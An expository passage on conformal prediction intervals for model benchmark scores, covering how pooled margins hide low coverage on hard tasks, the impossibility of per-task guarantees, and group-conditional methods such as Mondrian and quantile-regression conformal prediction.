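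The shared margin also affects how to read reported coverage. Researchers often check a conformal method by splitting their data at random many times and averaging the coverage over the splits. That average estimates marginal coverage, the share of hits in the whole table. To estimate the coverage of one calibration set, the evaluator has to keep that set fixed and test it on new tasks. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains, so the usual confidence intervals for a proportion apply.

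With more calibration tasks, every row of the table approaches 90%, but the columns can differ as much as before. This is because the margin settles at the 90th percentile of errors over the whole mix of tasks, and every task gets that same margin. If errors on week-long projects exceed it half the time, they will still do so with a million calibration tasks.

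## How far can coverage fall on hard tasks while the average holds?

If every task gets the same margin, 90% intervals can miss every task in a group that makes up a tenth of the tasks. They must cover some tasks in any larger group, because overall coverage is the average of the groups' coverages, weighted by their shares of the tasks.

### The α/p bound

Suppose hard tasks make up a share p of all tasks. The overall chance of a miss is

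P(miss) = p × P(miss | hard) + (1 − p) × P(miss | other).

If the method keeps this total at or below α, the first term alone cannot exceed α, because the second cannot be negative. Dividing by p gives

P(miss | hard) ≤ α/p.

When p is smaller than α, the right-hand side is above 1, so the bound doesn't exclude any value. The table gives the worst case for 90% intervals.

| Hard tasks' share of all tasks | Highest miss rate on hard tasks | Lowest coverage on hard tasks | Coverage on the other tasks in that case |
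|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 94.7% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* uses the 10% case to explain the problem. Prediction sets that always cover a group making up 90% of the population and never cover the remaining 10% still have 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives each patient a 95% range for the effect of a blood pressure drug, but whose ranges are always wrong for patients under 25. The bound allows this only if those patients are at most 5% of the total.

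Coverage on hard tasks can fall to zero while the average holds. Suppose 5% of tasks have errors above 25 points and the rest have errors below 10. With 100 calibration tasks, the margin is the 91st smallest error, so it stays below 10 points unless ten or more of those tasks are hard, which happens less than 3% of the time. Otherwise, the interval misses every hard task. A larger calibration set makes this more likely. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would exceed 10 points only if at least 100 of them were hard, and the expected number is 50.

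By the same arithmetic, the limit is tighter for large groups, and a group with 80% of the tasks has a miss rate of at most 12.5%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as the maximum shortfall below the stated coverage, α(1 − p)/p. This is 2.5 percentage points for that group and 40 points for a group with 20% of the tasks.

The derivation doesn't depend on conformal prediction or on what distinguishes the group, so the bound holds for every group at once, including groups the evaluator has never thought of. Barber and colleagues use the bound to show that running the method at the stricter level αδ keeps the miss rate at or below α in every group with a share of at least δ. An evaluator who wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of the tasks can report 98% intervals, which need at least 49 calibration tasks. Barber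 and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory because the intervals become very wide.

### Easy and hard tasks with one margin

Suppose 80% of the tasks in a suite are easy to predict, with absolute errors spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. The other 20% are hard, with absolute errors spread evenly between 0 and 40 points. Suppose also, for now, that the evaluator has enough calibration tasks that the margin equals the 90th percentile of all errors.

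No easy task has an error above 10, so for any margin q between 10 and 40, all the misses are hard tasks. The overall miss rate is 0.2 × (40 − q)/40. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives q = 20.

| Tasks | Share | Absolute errors | Coverage with a 20-point margin | Margin needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0 to 10 | 100% | 9 |
| Hard | 20% | 0 to 40 | 50% | 36 |
| All | 100% | 0 to 40 | 90% | 20 |

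The intervals, all 40 points wide, contain the score on every easy task but on only half of the hard ones. Half is the lowest coverage the bound allows for a group the size of the hard tasks. For 90% coverage, the intervals would have to be 18 points wide on easy tasks and 72 on hard ones.

More calibration tasks would not change these widths or coverages. Zhong, Wang and colleagues give a general formula in which a group's shortfall, with unlimited data, is the share of its errors that lie between the pooled margin and the margin the group needs. Here those margins are 20 and 36, and the gap between them spans 16 of the 40 points in the hard tasks' range, so the shortfall is 40 percentage points.

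Coverage on hard tasks also becomes erratic when the calibration set is small. If all the misses are hard tasks, each 1-point change in overall coverage changes coverage on hard tasks by 5 points. The standard deviation of hard-task coverage across calibration sets is then roughly 14 points with 100 calibration tasks and just under 5 points with 1,000. One in eighteen calibration sets of 100 tasks gives overall coverage below 85%, which in this case means coverage below 25% on hard tasks.

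Reporting 98% intervals would raise the margin to 36 points, enough for 90% coverage on hard tasks. But the intervals for easy tasks would then be 72 points wide, four times the necessary width.

Using a 9-point margin for easy tasks and a 36-point margin for hard ones would give both groups 90% coverage and reduce the average interval width from 40 points to 28.8. Margins of 10 and 20 points would reduce it further, to 24, the smallest possible with 90% overall coverage, but would miss half of the hard tasks, as the pooled intervals do. This illustrates the warning in *A Gentle Introduction* that the procedure with the smallest average set size "is not necessarily the best".

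Coverage in real groups usually falls less than in the worst case, because their errors overlap more with those of other tasks. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, trace uneven coverage to differences between groups in how their errors are distributed. A group's coverage is the share of its errors that fall within the margin, and overall coverage is the same share for all tasks. Coverage on hard tasks therefore stays close to the average when their errors are distributed similarly to those of all tasks.

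Zhong, Wang and colleagues measured such gaps in forecasts of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. In one cohort, nominal 90% bands covered 33 of 40 visits by the patients with the most severe symptoms, or 82.5%. Forty visits are too few to rule out a true coverage of 90%. Their comparison of 90 larger groups is stronger evidence. Coverage was lower in groups whose own margin was larger relative to the pooled one (correlation −0.83).

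### Larger spread or a biased predictor

A group's errors can be large because its scores vary widely around the predictions or because the predictor is consistently too high or too low for that group. The absolute errors alone do not distinguish between these two causes.

Bias can lower coverage even without extra spread. As before, predictions for 80% of tasks miss by up to 10 points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. On the remaining 20%, the errors have the same spread, but the rule overestimates by 15 points on average, so each prediction is between 5 and 25 points too high. The pooled 90% margin is now 15 points, because 0.2 × (25 − 15)/20 = 0.1. Coverage is again 100% for the larger group and 50% for the smaller one. All the missed scores fall below their intervals, so an evaluator who relied on the lower limits would overestimate the model on half of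 the tasks in the smaller group.

The evaluator can correct the bias by subtracting 15 points from each prediction in the biased group. Both groups then have errors of up to 10 points, so a 9-point margin gives each 90% coverage, and all the intervals shrink from 30 points wide to 18. In the earlier example, if the hard tasks' errors were balanced around zero, no such correction would help, and those tasks would need wider intervals unless the evaluator found a better predictor.

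An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by averaging the signed errors. The average would be 15 points in the biased group and about zero in a group that only has a larger spread. The bias correction should come from the fitting set or other data outside the calibration set.

Widening the interval also restores coverage in a biased group, but makes the interval wider than necessary. An interval centred on the uncorrected prediction would need a margin of 23 points on each side, for a width of 46. *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines* (2024) finds that the upper bound on the length of symmetric intervals grows linearly with the size of the bias, and that intervals with separate upper and lower margins can be shorter when the bias is large. In this example, an interval from 24 to 6 points below the prediction would cover 90% of the biased group with a width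 of 18.

Bias of this kind is likely where the fitting set contains few examples. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes that groups underrepresented in the training data may get lower coverage because the model is less accurate for them. A rule fitted mostly on short tasks may give overly optimistic predictions for long ones. Adding long tasks to the fitting set could then improve their coverage, but adding more tasks in the same mix to the calibration set would not.

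### Decisions for which the average is enough

Marginal coverage lets us forecast the total number of misses. If each of 400 future tasks has at most a 10% chance of a miss, averaged over the mix of tasks and the draw of the calibration set, the expected number of misses is at most 40. Marques likewise describes marginal coverage as a statement about the expected share of hits in a batch.

Some decisions depend only on that total. Suppose someone at an organisation has to spend two hours on a review whenever a score falls outside its interval. For 400 tasks, the organisation should expect about 40 reviews, or 80 hours. In the worked example, all 40 would come from the 80 hard tasks, but this would not change the budget. The organisation should allow for some variation, because with only 100 calibration tasks the number of reviews has a standard deviation of about 13.

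If some misses take longer to review than others, planning the reviews requires knowing how many misses to expect in each group. Suppose a review takes one hour for an easy task and ten for a hard one. Someone who assumed that the intervals miss 10% of each group would plan for 32 easy reviews and 8 hard ones, or 112 hours. But all 40 expected misses are on hard tasks, so the expected review time is 400 hours. The forecast also depends on the mix of tasks staying the same. If half of the tasks were hard, overall coverage would drop to 75%.

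Average coverage also suits a broader class of cautious decisions. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study someone who chooses an action for each case and promises a minimum result. The promise must hold in at least 90% of cases overall, and the average promised minimum should be as high as possible. Given a prediction interval, they recommend choosing the action whose worst outcome within the interval is best.

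Suppose a person would certainly score 50 on a task. If the interval for the model's score is 44 to 80, the rule assigns the task to the person and guarantees a score of 50. If the interval is 55 to 69, it assigns the task to the model and guarantees at least 55. The guarantee holds whenever the interval contains the model's score, so 90% coverage is enough for it to hold at least 90% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule, with the best possible prediction sets, does as well as any policy based on full knowledge of the data distribution.

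Those best sets can have different coverage on different cases. The calculation divides a total allowance of coverage among the cases to raise the average promise, and may give less to cases where more coverage would lower the promise a lot. For this decision maker, the best solution can therefore include low coverage on hard tasks. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) states that using average coverage in this way requires the objective to be an average over cases too.

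Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, object that a guarantee that holds on average does not make any particular decision safe, because safer decisions elsewhere can offset a risky one. In the worked example, a prediction of 75 gives an interval from 55 to 95, so the rule assigns the task to the model with a guaranteed minimum score of 55. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a hard task with this prediction scores below 55 a quarter of the time, and an easy one never does. If the model does every task in the suite, with minimums set in the same way, only 5% of scores fall below their minimum. If an evaluator leaves the easy tasks to people and uses the intervals only for the hard ones, a quarter of the scores do. Zhu and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action, so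 if a policy recommends surgery for some patients, the guarantee must hold among those patients.

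## Why can no distribution-free method guarantee coverage for every task?

An evaluator worried about hard tasks might ask for 90% coverage on each task separately, so that no average could hide a failure. The method would then have to satisfy

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every x and for every distribution the data might have. "Almost every" allows exceptions only if their total probability is zero. The left-hand side is the conditional coverage at x, which still averages over calibration sets. Split conformal prediction can fall short of this, as the 50% coverage on hard tasks showed, and no other method can guarantee it with informative intervals.

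### The impossibility theorem

Vovk proved this by adapting a lemma of Lei and Wasserman, who studied the problem in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). The theorem applies to feature values that another task has zero chance of matching exactly, as when the features include a continuous measurement. At almost every such value, a method with the guarantee must return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, so the expected length is infinite.

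This is true for every distribution, however regular. Even if every score in the data lies within a point of its prediction, a method with the guarantee must still give these useless intervals.

Intervals for scores from 0 to 100 cannot be infinite, but *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* proves that their expected length must be at least 1 − α times the whole range, or 90 points for a 90% guarantee. Reporting the whole range nine times in ten, at random, and an empty set otherwise would achieve that minimum. For pass/fail tasks, Vovk's version of the result requires each outcome to be in the prediction set with probability at least 90%, so the set contains at least 1.8 of the two outcomes on average.

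### The proof

Suppose an evaluator has 400 tasks with known scores, drawn independently from a distribution P. Let R be a region of feature values that contains one task in 100,000. A second distribution, P′, is identical to P except that all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely inside R. All 400 tasks fall outside R with probability 99.6%, so the evaluator can almost never tell the two distributions apart.

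Under P′, a new task in R has a score drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. The evaluator chooses the interval without seeing that score, so the chance of covering it is the interval's length divided by 100. The guarantee requires a chance of at least 90%, so intervals in R must be at least 90 points long on average under P′. Since the data look the same under P at least 99.6% of the time, the average length under P must be at least 89.6 points. We can place R anywhere and make it as small as we like, and shrinking it raises this minimum toward 90 points.

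Some outcomes, such as the cost of a run, have no fixed upper limit. P′ can then spread the outcomes in R over a range of a thousand or a million, and the interval must still include nine-tenths of that range on average, so no finite length is enough.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* derives the same conclusion from a theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. A prediction set consists of the scores that a statistical test does not reject, so a short interval requires a test that rejects many scores. But a valid test can rarely reject data that look almost exactly like data its null hypothesis allows.

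A sudden change can occur within a tiny region. For example, two coding tasks can have nearly the same length and estimated human time while one has a faulty grader that fails every correct solution. A sample without such a task would not reveal the difference.

The theorem limits what an evaluator can guarantee. A method's intervals might cover 90% of outcomes on every task in a benchmark, but the evaluator couldn't establish this from a finite sample without making assumptions about the distribution.

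In *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) study the difference between a person's outcomes with and without a treatment, where nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. They prove that any distribution-free prediction set for this difference has infinite expected length, even when there are no features to condition on.

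*Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) constructs a second distribution that produces exactly the same observed data as the first. When the observed data contain too little information about the outcome, even someone who knew the true distribution of those data could not give an informative set, so collecting more data would not help. In Vovk's setting, by contrast, someone who knew the true distribution could give a good interval for each task.

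### Coverage in every large subgroup

Barber and colleagues asked whether a slightly weaker guarantee would escape the theorem. Their version, approximate conditional coverage, ignores very small subgroups. For every distribution and every subgroup G with a share of at least δ of all tasks, it requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, coverage must be at least 95% in every possible subgroup with at least a tenth of the tasks. Setting δ = 1 requires only marginal coverage, and letting δ shrink to zero requires coverage for every task.

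The α/p bound gives a simple method, which is to construct intervals with marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. Here that means 99.5% intervals, which require at least 199 calibration tasks. Barber and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that essentially no distribution-free method can do better.

To state the theorem, let L_P(1 − a) be the smallest average length of any prediction intervals with marginal coverage of at least 1 − a under P, even if their designer knows P. If a method has approximate conditional coverage, then for every P in which no single feature value has positive probability,

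E[length of C(X)] ≥ inf over c in [0, 1] of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L_P(1 − cαδ),

where "inf" means the greatest lower bound, usually just the smallest value.

At c = 1, the right-hand side is L_P(1 − αδ), the best possible average length for 99.5% intervals. Other values of c describe a randomised version of the simple method, in which the evaluator computes intervals at level 1 − cαδ, reports them with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and otherwise reports an empty set. For c = 0.5, the evaluator computes 99.75% intervals and reports an empty set about 2.6% of the time.

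Suppose the best possible predictor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points on every task. Intervals 39 points wide then cover 95% of outcomes on each task, and therefore in every subgroup. But a distribution-free method that guarantees 95% coverage in every subgroup with a tenth of the tasks must give intervals at least 56 points wide on average. For subgroups with a hundredth of the tasks, the minimum is 70 points. The extra width is required even though the spread of errors is the same on every task here, because the guarantee must also hold for data where it varies.

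Roughly, the extra width is needed because the missed tasks might themselves form a subgroup. When no two tasks have the same features, we cannot tell from a finite sample whether scores vary randomly or depend on the features in some very irregular way. If the features determine the scores, they also determine which tasks the intervals miss. If the intervals miss 2% of all tasks, those tasks and another 8% form a subgroup with a miss rate of 20%. To keep the miss rate at or below 5% in every subgroup that contains a tenth of the tasks, the intervals can miss only 0.5% of tasks overall. Misses from empty sets reported at random are instead spread evenly over all subgroups, which is why the theorem has to allow for values of c below 1.

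### Limiting the subgroups

The missed tasks matter less if the evaluator promises coverage only for certain kinds of subgroups, such as all tasks within some distance of a given task. In Barber and colleagues' method for this case, the evaluator takes each new task, finds every subgroup of the chosen kind that contains it and enough calibration tasks, computes a margin for each subgroup, and uses the largest. The guarantee holds for any class of subgroups, although finding the largest margin may be impractical when the class is infinite.

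Whether the intervals are informative depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can divide in every possible way. The class of subgroups of the form "all tasks longer than t minutes" has a VC dimension of 1, because it can include or exclude any single task but can't include a shorter task while excluding a longer one. The class of balls, which contain everything within some distance of a central point, has a VC dimension of d + 1 for tasks with d features.

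A very flexible class can pick out almost any set of missed tasks. Barber and colleagues show that the lower bound from Theorem 2 also applies when there are n tasks in total and the class has a VC dimension of at least 2n + 2. Their result covers methods whose guarantee also holds for exchangeable data, and the class must be able to divide almost every set of 2n + 2 points in every possible way. Balls meet that condition when there are enough features. Lee, Jung and Nam used 151 features to predict task difficulty. With that many continuous features, balls have a VC dimension of 152, so an evaluator with 75 or fewer tasks could do essentially no better than the simple method.

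Conversely, the method's intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is far below δn/(log n)², where n is now the number of calibration tasks. With 1,000 calibration tasks and δ = 0.1, this expression is about 2. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so this is a rough guide, but the theorem offers little assurance at the size of most AI evaluations. Coverage is much easier to guarantee for a short list of groups named in advance.

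### Assuming that similar tasks behave similarly

The impossibility proof also fails if scores cannot change abruptly between similar tasks. Under this smoothness assumption, an evaluator can give more weight to calibration tasks that resemble the new one, and coverage at each feature value approaches the target as the amount of data grows. Vovk points out that the theorem does not rule out such large-sample guarantees, and Lei and Wasserman constructed a method that has one while keeping marginal coverage at every sample size.

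Conditional coverage improves more slowly with more features. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the error in conditional coverage is of order (log n/n)^(s/(2s + d)), where n is the number of calibration tasks, s measures smoothness and d is the number of features. For s = 1 and one feature, going from 1,000 to 100,000 calibration tasks reduces this quantity by a factor of about 3.9. With ten features, the same increase reduces it by a factor of only about 1.4.

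The evaluator must also assume this smoothness, because they cannot use data from outside a region to check that scores inside it behave the same way.

### Guarantees for most tasks

Another option is to require good coverage on most tasks rather than all of them. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that marginal coverage already implies such a guarantee. For any δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of tasks have conditional coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With 90% intervals and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of tasks have coverage of 50% or more. At δ = 0.1 the guaranteed coverage falls to zero, and smaller values of δ are no more informative, so the result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

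Colombo gets a stronger bound from the variance V of conditional coverage across tasks. At least a share 1 − δ of tasks have coverage of at least

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

For 95% intervals on four public data sets, Colombo's estimates of V averaged between 0.007 and 0.015, depending on the method and data set. If V is 0.01, at least 90% of cases have coverage of 65% or more, compared with 50% from the simpler bound. But the version of this bound that uses an estimate of V assumes a known limit on the error in estimating conditional coverage at each point. The data alone cannot supply such a limit, by the same argument as in the impossibility proof.

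A method can also aim directly at fewer tasks with high miss rates. Write m(x) for the miss rate at feature value x. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, describe a family of targets of the form

(E[m(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1, this is marginal coverage. Larger values of k give more weight to high miss rates, and as k grows without limit, the target approaches coverage for every task. The share of tasks with a miss rate of ε or more is at most (α/ε)^k. With α = 0.1, the share of tasks with a miss rate of 20% or more is at most a half for k = 1, a quarter for k = 2 and an eighth for k = 3.

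In the earlier example with a 20-point margin, the miss rate was 50% on the hard fifth of tasks and zero on the rest, so the average squared miss rate is 0.05, five times the limit of 0.01 for k = 2. If all hard tasks have the same error distribution, the margin would have to be about 31 points to meet the limit, which would cover 78% of outcomes on hard tasks.

This target is hard to reach with one outcome per task, because a single hit or miss gives very little information about that task's miss rate. Lee and Ren therefore control miss rates averaged over neighbourhoods of similar tasks, or over other weightings the evaluator chooses. Their method for k = 2 draws neighbourhoods at random and assigns two calibration tasks to each. If both tasks fall inside the neighbourhood, the chance that the intervals miss both is the square of the neighbourhood's miss rate. The method picks the smallest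 margin that keeps the estimated average of these squares at or below α².

This guarantee is exact and distribution-free, but it can require a lot of data. By Lee and Ren's formula, the margin for a 90% target is infinite until there are about 100 pairs in which both tasks fall inside their neighbourhood. If each neighbourhood contains a tenth of all tasks, only one pair in 100 qualifies, so the evaluator needs about 20,000 calibration tasks. If each contains half, about 800 are enough, but neighbourhoods that large can mix easy and hard tasks.

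### A task that can be run again

The impossibility theorem does not apply to feature values that have positive probability. Vovk notes that for such a value, a method can calibrate only on the examples that share it. An evaluator can often produce matching examples by running the same task again. The unit of evaluation is then a run, and the interval should contain the score on the next run of that task.

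A 90% interval needs at least nine earlier runs, by the same rank argument that shows it needs nine calibration tasks. Suppose the predicted score for a task is 62, and then nine runs score 52, 57, 59, 61, 64, 66, 68, 71 and 77. The largest error is 15, so the interval runs from 47 to 77.

The runs must be exchangeable, which usually means using the same model, prompt, tools and time limit. As with calibration tasks, the 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of nine runs. Being 95% sure that a particular set gives at least 90% coverage takes 29 runs.

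A simple rule for a pass-or-fail task uses nine runs. If the prediction is "pass" and all nine runs pass, the prediction set contains only "pass", and a single failure adds "fail" to the set. A miss requires nine passes followed by a failure. The probability of this is at most 3.9%, which occurs when the model passes 90% of the time.

A fixed benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so each has a positive probability of being drawn, but this helps only if the evaluator reruns them. Suppose an evaluator calibrates on 100 independent draws from 500 equally likely tasks. Any given task has an 82% chance of being absent from the sample. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every task then requires an expected interval length of at least 72 points out of 100, by the argument in the impossibility proof. Running each task nine times would avoid this problem but would require 4,500 runs in total.

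Nine runs of one task give no guarantee for a task the model has never attempted. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) considers repeated measurements of many cases, which is equivalent to running each calibration task several times. Guaranteeing coverage for every new task is still impossible when features are continuous, but two runs per task are enough to meet the k = 2 target for the tasks themselves, without averaging over neighbourhoods.

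The method takes the smaller of the two errors for each calibration task. This error exceeds the margin only if both runs are misses, which happens with probability m(x)². The evaluator then sets the margin so that a new task's smaller error exceeds it with probability at most α², or 1% for a 90% target. The 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration tasks with two runs each. Under that limit, at most one new task in nine can have a miss rate above 30%, whereas marginal coverage alone allows one in three. If the evaluator reruns only certain kinds of tasks, the guarantee applies to the mix of tasks that were rerun.

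Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with two measurements each, used half the cases for calibration, and set a coverage target of 80%. When the noise varied between cases and every case got the same margin, the ordinary method's average squared miss rate was 0.111, far above the limit of 0.04. The new method reduced this to about 0.041, but only by widening the intervals until the average miss rate was 10% instead of 20%. When they first divided each error by an estimate of the noise, the ordinary method was already close to the limit, at 0.041, and the new method's intervals were hardly wider.

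## What can be guaranteed for groups of tasks named in advance?

An evaluator can guarantee 90% coverage within each of a few groups, such as easy tasks and hard tasks, although no method can guarantee it for every individual task and still give informative intervals. Statisticians call this group-conditional coverage. The evaluator has to choose the groups before looking at the calibration errors, and each group needs enough calibration tasks.

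### A separate margin for each group

Mondrian conformal prediction divides the tasks into groups that do not overlap and carries out split conformal prediction separately in each. The name refers to Piet Mondrian, who painted grids of rectangles. For a new task in group g, the evaluator sorts the errors of the n_g calibration tasks in that group and uses the k-th smallest as the margin, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n_g + 1)⌉. If the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable, then for every group that has a positive probability,

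P(Y ∈ C(X) | X is in group g) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof applies the rank argument within the group. Given which tasks belong to group g, every order of those tasks is still equally likely, so a new task in the group has the same chance of taking each of the n_g + 1 ranks. The interval contains its score if the rank is k or lower, which happens with probability at least k/(n_g + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the step about order by noting that swapping two tasks from the same group doesn't change which positions the group occupies in the data.

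In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, Mondrian conformal prediction with plenty of calibration data replaces the pooled margin of 20 points with the margins each group needs for 90% coverage, which are 9 points for easy tasks and 36 for hard ones. The average margin falls to 14.4 points. Overall coverage also stays at 90% if the mix of easy and hard tasks changes, as long as the tasks within each group don't change.

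The average width does not always fall. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) compares the two methods on five data sets, each divided into four groups. On data about concrete, the Mondrian intervals were 2.6% wider on average than the pooled ones, but they were 27% narrower in one group and 35% wider in another.

### How many calibration tasks a group needs

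If the evaluator has 100 calibration tasks, about 20 will be hard, and the margin for hard tasks is the 19th smallest of 20 errors. Average coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. Coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6 points, by the same Beta distribution as for a whole calibration set. About 7% of calibration sets would give coverage below 80% on hard tasks. The pooled margin is still far worse, with coverage of about 50% on hard tasks and a standard deviation of about 14 points.

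The next table shows what happens when an evaluator divides 500 calibration tasks into equal groups.

| Groups | Tasks per group | 90% interval: rank | Standard deviation of coverage in a group | 95% interval: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 451st | 1.3 points | 476th |
| 5 | 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 96th |
| 10 | 50 | 46th | 4.1 points | 49th |
| 25 | 20 | 19th | 6.3 points | 20th |
| 50 | 10 | 10th | 8.3 points | none (infinite margin) |
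| 100 | 5 | none (infinite margin) | – | none (infinite margin) |

A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration tasks in every group, as *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) points out. An evaluator with 100 tasks in ten groups of ten therefore can't give a finite 95% interval for any group, although 100 tasks would be more than enough for a single pooled margin. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that below this limit no deterministic rule can do better if it uses only the group's own data and ignores their order. They leave open whether methods that borrow data from other groups can do better.

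These minimum sizes give finite but unstable intervals. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples, and *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) gives a similar figure for a stable margin. By that standard, 500 tasks are enough for five groups.

More groups also make it more likely that at least one gets too small a margin by chance. With ten groups of 20 tasks each, there is about a 51% chance that coverage is below 80% in at least one group. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage in all ten groups, an evaluator needs at least 51 tasks in each, compared with 29 for a single group.

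Small groups also get wider intervals, because using n + 1 instead of n makes a larger difference. For 22 tasks and a 90% target, the margin has to cover 21 of them, or 95%.

An evaluator can merge small groups, but the guarantee then applies only to the merged group. An evaluator can also move each group's margin towards the pooled margin, especially for small groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) does this for small demographic groups, giving each group's own margin a weight between 0.39 and 0.88. These margins are more stable, but the rank argument no longer guarantees their coverage. In the example with easy and hard tasks, weighting the group and pooled margins equally would give hard tasks a margin of 28 points, which covers only 70% of their scores.

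### Groups that overlap

Suppose an evaluator has 400 calibration tasks, of which 80 are long, 40 are about security and 8 are both. Mondrian conformal prediction would require four groups, one for each combination of length and topic, and the group of 8 would be too small for a finite 90% interval. As Aldirawi and Guo note, m overlapping groups can produce 2^m combinations, so ten yes-or-no features could produce 1,024.

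With Barber and colleagues' method, the evaluator would instead compute one margin from all 80 long tasks and another from all 40 security tasks, and use the larger for any task that is both. If the margins are 36 points for long tasks and 25 for security tasks, the margin for a long security task is 36. Both groups have at least 90% coverage, because widening an interval cannot reduce coverage, but coverage for security tasks as a whole is higher than required. Aldirawi and Guo point out that guarantees for overlapping groups do not generally imply a guarantee for all tasks together, unless the evaluator adds "all tasks" to the list of groups.

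Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid most of this excess width by fitting the margins for all groups together. They use quantile regression, which chooses margins to minimise a total penalty over the tasks. For a task with error S and margin t, the penalty is

(1 − α)(S − t) if S ≥ t, and α(t − S) if S < t.

With α = 0.1, raising the margin by one point reduces the loss by 0.9 for each error above the margin and increases it by 0.1 for each error below. These changes cancel out when there are nine errors below the margin for each one above. A single margin for all tasks would therefore be the 90th percentile of the errors.

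To protect groups, the method lets the margin depend on group membership:

margin = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if long) + b₂ × (1 if about security).

If b₀ = 9, b₁ = 27 and b₂ = 10, the margin is 9 points for an ordinary task, 36 for a long one, 19 for a security task and 46 for a long security task. Changing b₁ changes the margin only for long tasks, so the best fit must balance the errors above and below the margin among long tasks. It must also balance them among security tasks because of b₂, and among all tasks because of b₀.

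The regression also includes the new task. For each possible score, the evaluator adds the new task to the calibration data with the error it would then have, refits the three coefficients and keeps the score if that error is no larger than the fitted margin. The predictor itself stays fixed. If the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, then for every group G on the list,

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α.

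If, in addition, the errors have a continuous distribution given the features, coverage in G is at most

1 − α + m/((n + 1) × P(X ∈ G)),

where m is the number of groups on the list. With 400 calibration tasks and three groups (all, long and security), coverage is between 90% and 93.7% on long tasks and between 90% and 97.5% on security tasks.

The lower bound holds because the regression treats the new task like the others. Of the n + 1 tasks, at most about a tenth of those in each group have errors above their margins, and the new task is no more likely than any calibration task in its group to be one of them. If the regression leaves out the new task, the coefficients adapt to the calibration errors alone and the margins tend to be too small. In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues found that an earlier method of this kind, by Jung and colleagues, had noticeably low coverage with only 5 to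 10 coefficients per 100 calibration points.

Coverage can exceed 90% because a few errors lie exactly on the fitted margins and count as covered. A randomised version of the method removes this excess by using a random number to decide whether to include these borderline cases. Coverage is then exactly 1 − α in every group, even when the errors are not continuously distributed, but two evaluators with the same data can report different intervals. For a separate group of eight tasks with no ties, the randomised version uses the largest error as the margin nine times in ten and an infinite margin otherwise. This gives coverage of exactly 90% (0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1), but only by sometimes reporting an interval that contains no information.

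Gibbs and colleagues prove that if an error is too large for the prediction set, all larger errors are too. The evaluator therefore only has to find one cutoff instead of refitting for every possible score, which would be slow. Most of the computation is a single regression on the calibration data, and each new task then needs only a quick update.

The guarantee covers the listed groups but not their combinations. In the example, long security tasks are a fifth of all security tasks, so the intervals could miss half of them while still covering 90% of security tasks. Adding the combination to the list gives each of the four combinations its own margin. The method is then equivalent to Mondrian conformal prediction, and eight tasks are again too few. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) tested the method with a coefficient for every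 combination of four overlapping groups. Its coverage was accurate in simulations where ordinary split conformal prediction did worse. Because each combination had its own coefficient, this test doesn't show how well the simple sum of coefficients works for combinations.

Coverage sometimes improves for groups that are not on the list. Gibbs and colleagues predicted crime rates in US communities, with margins that could vary with the percentage of residents in each of four racial groups. Coverage also improved in the communities where those percentages were highest, although no theorem guaranteed it there.

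### Kandinsky conformal prediction

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows groups to overlap and membership to depend on the outcome as well as the features. Membership can also be a probability, which is useful when the evaluator can only estimate whether a task belongs to a group.

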